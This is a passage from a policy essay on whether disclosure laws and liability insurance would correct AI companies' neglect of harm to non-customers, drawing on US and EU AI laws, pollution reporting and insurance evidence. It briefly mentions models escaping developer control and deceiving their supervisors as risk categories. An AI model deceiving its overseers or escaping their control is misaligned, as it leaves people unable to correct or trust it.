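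The AI LEAD Act, an older Senate bill from September 2025, has a wider reach. It would let people sue over defective design or a failure to warn, and according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, it would cancel contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. Canceling those terms would mainly help customers, since strangers have no contract with the company. The newer proposals do more for strangers, but three of the four concentrate on hacking or catastrophe. Hacked companies can often hire good lawyers already, while the victims of a biased screening model would gain little from any of the three.

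The administration has meanwhile softened its own threats. In October its AI task force warned developers to report incidents and repair the harm or face unspecified consequences. In November it urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for at least 12 months (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). Officials feared that the threat of punishment was discouraging companies from sharing information. Private lawsuits, which the advice didn't cover, create the same problem. A company that expects to pay for every harm it reveals has a reason to keep quiet, and victims who never hear about an incident can't sue over it.

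## Whether disclosure would correct the bias

Disclosure laws make companies publish what they know about harms, without a victim having to prove anything in court. But publication protects people only if the company has measured the harm and someone can make it respond.

All three steps took place in the case of the face-analysis software. Buolamwini and Gebru measured the error rates and published them with the companies' names, and the companies had customers to worry about. With the health algorithm, the first step failed because its maker had checked how well it predicted costs but not whom it overlooked. With Meta's scam advertisements, the second step failed because Meta had estimated what it earned from them, but the public found out only through leaked documents. The Kenyan labellers' case passed the first two steps when TIME published their pay and their accounts of the work, but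 nobody with power over OpenAI took it up.

Harm gets a response only if the company measures it, the company publishes the measurement, and someone can act on it. A duty to publish fixes only the second step. Suppose a company measures 90% of the harm it does to customers and publishes half of that, and someone can respond to 80% of what it publishes. Then 36% of the harm gets a response. Suppose also that the company measures only 20% of the harm it does to scattered strangers and publishes half of that, and someone can respond to 20% of what it publishes. Then 2% gets a response. If the company had to publish everything it measured, both shares would double, to 72% and 4%. Harm to customers would still be 18 times as likely to get a response. To reduce that ratio, a law would have to make the company measure more of the harm to strangers, or give strangers an ally who can act on the figures.

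### The Toxics Release Inventory

The best evidence on disclosure comes from American factories. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986 in response to the Bhopal gas leak two years earlier. Factories with at least ten employees that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report every year how many pounds of it they released into the air, water and land, and how much they sent elsewhere. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures in a database. The law covers routine pollution as well as accidents, and it doesn't limit how much a factory may release.

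Some companies reacted before the public saw any numbers. In 1988 Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90% within about four years. The first figures came out in June 1989. James Hamilton, who studied the hazardous-waste firms, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen reported in 1997 that the firms whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

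This supports the market view, since investors pressured companies over harm to neighbours who might never buy from them. But $4.1 million is a small loss for a large manufacturer, and the firms with the worst figures may also have had the cheapest cuts left to make.

Factories' reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999. It is uncertain how much of that drop the inventory caused, because nobody has comparable figures from before it began and other pollution rules became stricter during the same years.

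Part of the reported fall may also not be real. Factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and a factory that drops below the reporting threshold disappears from the data even if it still pollutes. Lori Bennear calculated in 2008 that these disappearances could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared factories' reports with government air monitor readings in 2006 and found that the readings didn't always reflect the large reductions factories reported.

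Poorer neighbourhoods probably gained from disclosure, but not necessarily as much as others. Hamilton found in 1999 that plants cut their emissions of airborne carcinogens more where more residents voted. He used turnout as a sign of how likely residents were to organise. Plants also cut more where their emissions threatened to cause more cancers, so political strength wasn't the only influence. Kerry Ard found in 2015 that exposure to industrial air pollution had fallen for all racial groups between 1995 and 2004, but Black Americans remained more exposed than white Americans. Publishing emissions can therefore help every group and still leave a gap between them.

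Disclosed information is less likely to reach people harmed by AI companies than a factory's neighbours, who can look up the nearby plant. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not know which model to look up. AI companies' descriptions of their safety procedures are also harder to compare than the pounds of benzene emitted by factories.

### What the AI laws cover

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American state law specifically on frontier model safety. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, describes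 how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign.

The table gives each threshold for catastrophic or, in the EU's term, "systemic" risk. The last row covers a draft that members of the US House of Representatives published in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares that draft with the state laws.

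| Rule | Risk that counts | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | The same | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society from the most capable models, with no minimum number of victims | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
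| June House draft | The same numbers as SB 53, but not necessarily from a single incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

New York first set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, double California's, and lowered it when it aligned its definitions with California's.

The words "single incident" exclude most dispersed harm. If a thousand people killed themselves after separate conversations with one chatbot, California's law would not treat the deaths as a catastrophe. The law also counts only harm that happens in certain ways, such as a model helping to make a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. If a faulty medical model killed 60 patients, their deaths would probably not count.

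Most of the harms in the six cases fall outside the definition, including Grok's sexualised images, the labellers' trauma and the pollution in Memphis. The state laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so someone who builds a small app for making fake nude pictures doesn't have to report anything.

California also keeps individual incident reports confidential. From 2027 it will publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies. Officials may learn a lot from the reports, but investors and customers won't be able to compare developers as they compared factories in 1989.

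Europe's rules cover more victims. The code requires signatories to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but only if the risk is systemic. The definition of a serious incident is broader still, and includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which could cover discrimination. But companies send incident reports to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish them, and including breaches of EU law does little for a labeller in Nairobi.

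American legislators have largely adopted the companies' idea of a frontier risk. IAPP's *A view from DC* (2026) describes catastrophic risk as one of the few subjects of AI legislation to gain ground in 2026. These laws may still be worthwhile, but they will increase disclosure fastest where companies already publish the most. However, most state AI laws and proposals deal with other harms, such as bias and discrimination, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

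### The House draft and state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to publish their frameworks and hire independent auditors to check them. For three years, it would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models.

States could still regulate how people use a finished model. But *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content. The first law can help an illustrator find out whether a company used her drawings, and the second can help a woman show that a picture of her is fake. So the draft would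 remove some disclosure useful to ordinary third parties while adding more about catastrophes.

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the federal bill would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk but said existing state laws do far more for children and consumers. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal attempt so far but advised against passing it as written, preferring stronger federal powers and a narrower limit on the states. Supporters say a single federal standard would be easier to apply than a patchwork of state ones. That argument is reasonable where the rules overlap, but weaker where the federal bill has nothing to replace the state rule.

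The sponsors released the June draft for comment, and in July they turned its frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the new bill restores the "single incident" condition. Deaths that happen one at a time, which the June draft might have covered, would therefore not count. The new bill also restricts states on fewer subjects, namely transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but the summary mentions no three-year end date. A state could probably still make a company publish its error rates by race. That would have been less certain under the June draft, because a rule about testing a model before release might have counted as regulating its development.

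The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in early September. By September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November, three other members released their own outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Like the liability bills, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it.

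### What developers disclose without a specific duty

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies voluntarily disclose. Its 2025 edition scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, from training data to the effects of a finished model. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. In the first edition, in 2023, none of the ten developers had disclosed how many people its model affected or where those people lived.

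The average score has dropped since 2024 partly because the criteria became tougher and new companies were added. A high score doesn't show that a company protects people well. Reuel and colleagues point out that the index covers tests for harm only in broad terms, such as whether the developer reports evaluating unintentional harm. A developer can meet that criterion without revealing which people its model fails.

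Outsiders can test a model for prejudice, but only the developer can reliably report where its data came from or how it treats the people who label that data. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* adds that only companies hold the records of how their models respond to different populations and the internal reports of failures. Even companies' own monitoring can miss some users. The paper noted in 2025 that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing individual users, covered people who used Anthropic's app but not those who reached its models through another business's product.

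### Disclosure by affected group

To expose priority bias, a company would have to publish what happened to different groups when they reported the same kind of harm. The table gives an invented example involving reports of fake intimate pictures.

| Person in the picture | Reports received | Fixed within 30 days | Still open after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer | 1,000 | 80% | 5% |
| A non-customer in the United States | 1,000 | 60% | 20% |
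| A non-customer in Kenya | 20 | 25% | 60% |

The gap between the first two rows would deserve an explanation, and researchers could test that explanation with the methods already described. The last row would be ambiguous, because twenty reports might mean that the model rarely harms Kenyans or that Kenyans have no easy way to complain. The company would therefore also have to publish which languages it accepts reports in and whether someone without an account can file one. It could pay local groups to look for unreported cases.

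Test results need the same breakdown. A safety score averaged over all languages can look excellent even when the score for Hausa is poor. Developers say that regulators' demands are one reason they run tests, so requiring companies to publish results by language would probably lead some to measure them for the first time.

Publishing only the gap between groups is risky, because a company can close it by treating the better-off group worse. In 2006, Denmark began requiring larger employers to report pay by sex. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues found in 2022 that the pay gap shrank, but mainly because men's wages grew more slowly. Companies should therefore publish each group's result as well as the gap.

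New York City already requires something close to this for hiring software. Employers that use it to screen applicants must have an independent auditor compare how often it selects people of each sex and race, and must post the results. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found only 18 audits. Employers without one weren't necessarily breaking the law, because the law covers only software that weighs heavily in the decision, and each employer judges whether its own does. Rejected applicants can't check that judgment. The main danger of box-ticking is that a company can satisfy the rule, or decide it doesn't apply, without changing anything for the people the rule was meant to protect.

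An audit of the software's maker would reduce the opportunity for this, as would a standard test that the company doesn't choose and a regulator with the right to inspect the raw records.

### Privacy

A company can't report results by race without some information about race, and many people would rather an AI company didn't know theirs. Often the company doesn't need this information about its users. Buolamwini and Gebru used photographs of members of parliament, and a tester can write questions in Hausa without knowing anything about a company's Hausa-speaking users.

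Complaints and repairs are harder, because they involve real people. In one approach, Airbnb had an outside partner judge from guests' photographs and first names what race a host would probably assume, and removed the link to individual accounts before analysing the results. It reported that in 2021 guests perceived as white succeeded in booking 94.1% of the time, compared with 91.4% for those perceived as Black. However, these guests were customers, and a company knows much less about people who are not its customers.

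Statisticians usually hide figures for very small groups so that nobody can identify the people in them. That would remove the Kenyan row from some tables, and with it the victims the disclosure was meant to reveal. Combining figures from several years or neighbouring countries would keep some of the information, and a regulator could see the full figures in confidence.

### Lawsuits and safe harbours

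If a company publishes a table of unrepaired harms, people who might sue it could use the table as evidence. Reuel and colleagues suggest that fear of revealing unlawful uses of data is a likely reason few developers adopted standard forms for documenting their datasets. *Real-World Gaps* reaches a similar conclusion about records of deployed models, and argues that giving researchers access will probably require a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it discloses.

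How well this works depends on which liabilities the rule waives for companies that disclose. Suppose a company discovers a harm and would owe 4 in compensation to victims and 6 in fines and punitive damages if the harm became public. Outsiders have a 50% chance of finding it on their own, so silence costs the company 5 on average, while disclosure without a waiver costs 10. The company therefore keeps quiet, and victims receive only 2 on average.

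If a safe harbour cancels fines and punitive damages for companies that come forward but leaves compensation in place, disclosure costs the company 4, which is less than 5. The company therefore discloses, and the victims get their full 4. Cancelling compensation as well would also produce disclosure, but the people already harmed would have to bear their own losses.

The same rule fails when outsiders are unlikely to find the harm. If the chance is 10%, silence has an expected cost of 1, so the company still won't disclose at a cost of 4. In this example the safe harbour works only if the chance is above 40%, which would often be true for salient victims but seldom for dispersed ones. For disclosure to cost less than silence at 10%, a court or regulator would have to raise the total cost of a concealed harm that is found from 10 to more than 40. The example also assumes that the company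 has looked for the harm, but it may not look if it expects to have to publish what it finds. A safe harbour for dispersed victims therefore needs a duty to test and heavy penalties for concealment.

Aviation uses a limited version of this. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and it doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing.

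Researchers need a different protection. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. That would help outsiders find harms that a company hasn't looked for. It would also give companies more reason to disclose the harms they know about, since outsiders would be more likely to discover them.

Lawmakers could also require a company that wants protection to notify the people it harmed, where it can identify them. Anthropic did this when it told organisations about break-ins they hadn't noticed. If only a regulator receives the report, victims still don't know they have a claim.

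## Whether insurance would correct the bias

Liability insurance pays the people a company injures when the company is legally responsible. An insurer can still pay after the company goes bankrupt. If Character.AI went bankrupt, for example, insurance could help anyone with an unpaid claim against it.

Insurance could also change what a company does before an accident. A manager who expects to stay in a job for three years can easily ignore a disaster that might happen once in fifty years, but not a premium due this year. If a company has a 2% yearly chance of owing $500 million, an insurer will charge at least $10 million a year to cover it. A safeguard that halves the chance would save the company about $5 million a year in premiums.

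Insurers act like regulators in seven ways, according to Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance*. Besides pricing risk, they choose whom to cover, write conditions into contracts, manage claims, advise on preventing losses, pay for research and deal with public regulators. Fire insurers founded the association that drafts many American fire codes, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models.

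Some of this work protects strangers. Trout gives the example of headlights that don't blind oncoming drivers. A carmaker can't easily charge its own customers for that improvement, but insurers save money on the crashes it prevents.

### Moral hazard

Insurance can also create moral hazard, where a company takes less care because someone else will pay for an accident.

In Shavell's earlier example, moderate care costs a company 3 and cuts the chance of a loss of 100 from 15% to 10%. The table shows what the company expects to pay in total, assuming an insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

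| Company | Expected cost with no care | Expected cost with moderate care | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, can pay the full 100 | 15 | 13 | Takes moderate care |
| Uninsured, can pay only 50 | 7.5 | 8 | Takes no care |
| Fully insured, premium fixed at 15 | 15 | 18 | Takes no care |
| Fully insured, premium falls to 10 if it takes care | 15 | 13 | Takes moderate care |

Insurance makes the poorer company safer only if the insurer can tell whether the company is taking precautions. If the insurer can't tell, insurance makes the richer company more dangerous, because that company stops taking precautions it would have paid for without insurance.

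The poorer company also has no reason to buy insurance unless the law requires it. Going without costs it 7.5 on average, while the cheapest insured option costs 13.

Insurers can reduce moral hazard by inspecting a company, making it pay the first part of every claim, or refusing to pay if it breaks the terms of its policy.

### Trout's case for a narrow mandate

In a December 2025 paper, Trout examines when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh moral hazard. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is an early specialist in AI insurance and could gain from a law that made more companies buy such insurance. Trout says the company did not fund the research.

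Trout argues that insurers can improve on the care companies would take without insurance only if something keeps that care too low. Insurers have less to correct where customers already push a company to prevent accidents. Trout therefore expects insurance to add little for product accidents and small, frequent harms, and most for catastrophic accidents that injure third parties.

Trout then gives reasons why AI companies might take too little care over such catastrophes. They are racing for customers. Safety research is expensive at the start, and rivals can copy the results. A disaster like the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, but the company that caused it would bear only part of that loss. Many companies are also young, with confident founders who have never been through a catastrophe.

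Judgment-proofness matters less in this argument than one might expect. Trout estimates that insurers could cover roughly $20 billion at most for one company, and concludes that Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that much themselves, while start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. Trout was less sure about Anthropic, which then had annualised revenue of about $2 billion, according to the paper. Anthropic has since grown, taking in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, though it also made a large loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

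Trout thinks the ordinary insurance market won't fill the gap. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and managers tend to underestimate rare disasters. Trout suggests a law that would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine accidents. It would encourage them to use a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. It would also bar pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a captive's losses still fall on the parent.

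A single insurer could not lose customers to a laxer rival, and it would benefit from any safety research it paid for. In a mutual, each developer would have a reason to watch the others, because all of them would help pay for any one company's accident. But the developers would also own the mutual and could press it to treat them leniently. And if a single insurer misjudged a danger, there would be no competitor with a different estimate.

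### Oil and gas producers in Texas

The best evidence that compulsory cover can reduce harm comes from a 2001 Texas law that required oil and gas producers to post bonds or provide similar security. A bond is a financial company's promise to pay for work such as plugging an old well if the producer doesn't do it. The company charges a higher premium to producers it considers a bad risk.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measured the law's effects by comparing producers that already needed a bond with those that did not need one yet. This comparison was possible because producers had to comply when they renewed their licences, and renewals fell in different months.

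An earlier draft of the paper reported that about 6% of producers left the market immediately. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% did not change theirs. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) adds that small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably, while large drillers' did not change meaningfully. The firms with the worst environmental records left, and larger firms with better records took over most of the production.

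This fits the economic view well, since small firms were most able to escape a cleanup bill through bankruptcy. But a bond creates less moral hazard than ordinary insurance, because a bond seller that has to pay can demand the money back from the producer. The study is therefore better evidence about making companies prove they can pay than about letting an insurer take over their losses. Bond sellers could also check a producer's past behavior, whereas no AI developer has a long safety record.

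Required cover can also be too small. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow, contaminating land and water* reports that producers who post a separate bond for each well pay $2 per foot of depth, while plugging a well cost about $16 per foot in 2024. At those rates, the bond would cover about 13% of the cost. In one part of West Texas, where plugging costs $46.48 per foot, it would cover about 4%.

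Companies can also pass the risk to someone else. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue oil and gas wells were especially likely to go to lower-revenue firms, and that wells were less likely to be plugged after a transfer. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise*, reports that the bill for Texas's abandoned wells has reached a record $202 million and that taxpayers are paying a growing share. An AI company could similarly hand a risky model to a small contractor, unless the law also made the contractor buy enough insurance.

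### The sceptics and cyber insurance

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that people exaggerate how much insurers reduce harm. In their view, most of what insurers do only limits the carelessness that insurance creates. Making a company pay the first $1 million of each claim gives it more reason to be careful than full insurance would, but not more than having no insurance would. Trout accepts that having no insurance is the right comparison and tries to identify the cases where insurers still reduce harm.

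Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that AI will be one of them. They base this on cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking. Cyber insurers often asked companies to fill in a questionnaire about their defences but could do little to check the answers. CSIS estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature, and it never developed a reliable way to verify what companies had done.

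Insurers can even make it harder to learn from an accident, because they make money when fewer claims succeed, and both safety and concealment can reduce successful claims. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that lawyers handling a data breach, often chosen from an insurer's list, sometimes told investigators not to write a report, so that people suing the company couldn't get hold of it. That can reduce the insurer's payout, but victims and other companies learn less about what went wrong.

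Cyber insurance also had successes. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. This requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone. It works against a common kind of attack, and an insurer can check fairly easily whether a company uses it. Checking whether a new model will deceive the people supervising it is much harder.

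Past losses are a poor guide to AI's future losses because the technology changes so quickly, as Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims, businesses consider how* (2026) points out. It adds that better disclosure of risks and incidents could let insurers price a wider range of dangers. Insurance would then depend on the kind of reporting that AI companies now largely avoid. Until insurers have that information, the sceptics are probably right about most AI risks, though not about precautions that are known to work and easy to check.

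### How insurers treat AI in 2026

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a victim could lose a payout just by alleging that the company had used AI. Some insurers may never apply their exclusions. AIG said it had no current plans to use the one it filed.

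These insurers have practical reasons. They can't see how their customers use AI, and a single fault in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Past losses also range from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of policy. According to CSIS, cover was available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9 and excluded for 90. These counts overstate the gap, because a company needs only one suitable policy for each risk. For example, employers' policies still cover discrimination claims over AI hiring tools. An employer's insurer therefore has a reason to ask whether anyone has tested the software for bias, which could protect applicants who never learn why they were rejected.

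A few insurers sell policies designed for AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re itself evaluated, and Beazley's staff ask companies how they manage AI before agreeing to cover them. These are the inspections and conditions that supporters of insurance hope for, but the specialist policies provide at most $25 million to $50 million of cover per customer.

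The largest developers need far more than that. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its copyright settlement. Anthropic also warned investors in that filing that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers, which Trout would bar.

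Developers also use contracts to limit their liability. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google make an exception for intellectual property claims against their customers, which they will cover, but not for claims over discrimination, injury or fraud. People outside the contract haven't agreed to these caps, but if they sue the business that used the model, that business may be too small to pay and unable to recover the money from the developer.

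Some proposals address losses too large for ordinary insurers. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal programme like the one for nuclear accidents, in which the government would pay for losses above a set level. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) favours catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Both could help compensate victims, but they would make a company safer only if its own precautions lowered the price of its cover. Trout notes that the American programmes for nuclear accidents and terrorism charge roughly flat rates.

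### Victims without a claim

A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. In comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold told a California working group that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that doesn't expect to pay for a harm has nothing to insure.

Suppose that 20% of the harm a company does to strangers leads to successful claims, and that the company could pay only a quarter of what it owed. Its internalization rate for strangers is then 5%. Compulsory insurance that covered every claim, with premiums that reflected the risk, would raise the rate to 20%. Neither the company nor its insurer would pay for the other 80% of the harm.

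Insurers would also copy the company's existing priorities. In the first two-group example, the harms are 100 each and the rates are 81% for customers and 4% for strangers. If an insurer could halve either harm by spending 10 on inspections, it would save 40.5 in claims by inspecting for harm to customers but only 2 by inspecting for harm to strangers. It would therefore pay only for the customer inspections, although either set would prevent 50 units of harm.

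Even people who can sue may get little because of a policy's limits. Trout describes a data breach that affects 100,000 customers under a policy that pays at most $5 million for any one error, or $50 per customer. Such a limit hardly matters when one family sues, but it can leave the insurer with little reason to care whether a breach affects 100,000 people or a million.

Deliberate harm is another gap. A man who makes a fake nude picture of a colleague can't insure himself against the consequences, and the company that made the image model needs cover only if a court might hold it responsible. The Kenyan labellers, and the Hausa speakers who got dangerous advice, had no obvious claim against the developer, so its insurer had no reason to ask about them.

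Trout's mandate would not change this, because it is meant for catastrophes. Even then, it would help only if the law made developers liable for them. California's SB 53 does not create that liability, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out, and it limits penalties to $1 million per violation. Insurers would have a reason to protect the victims whom the courts now miss only if legislators first gave those victims a legal claim.
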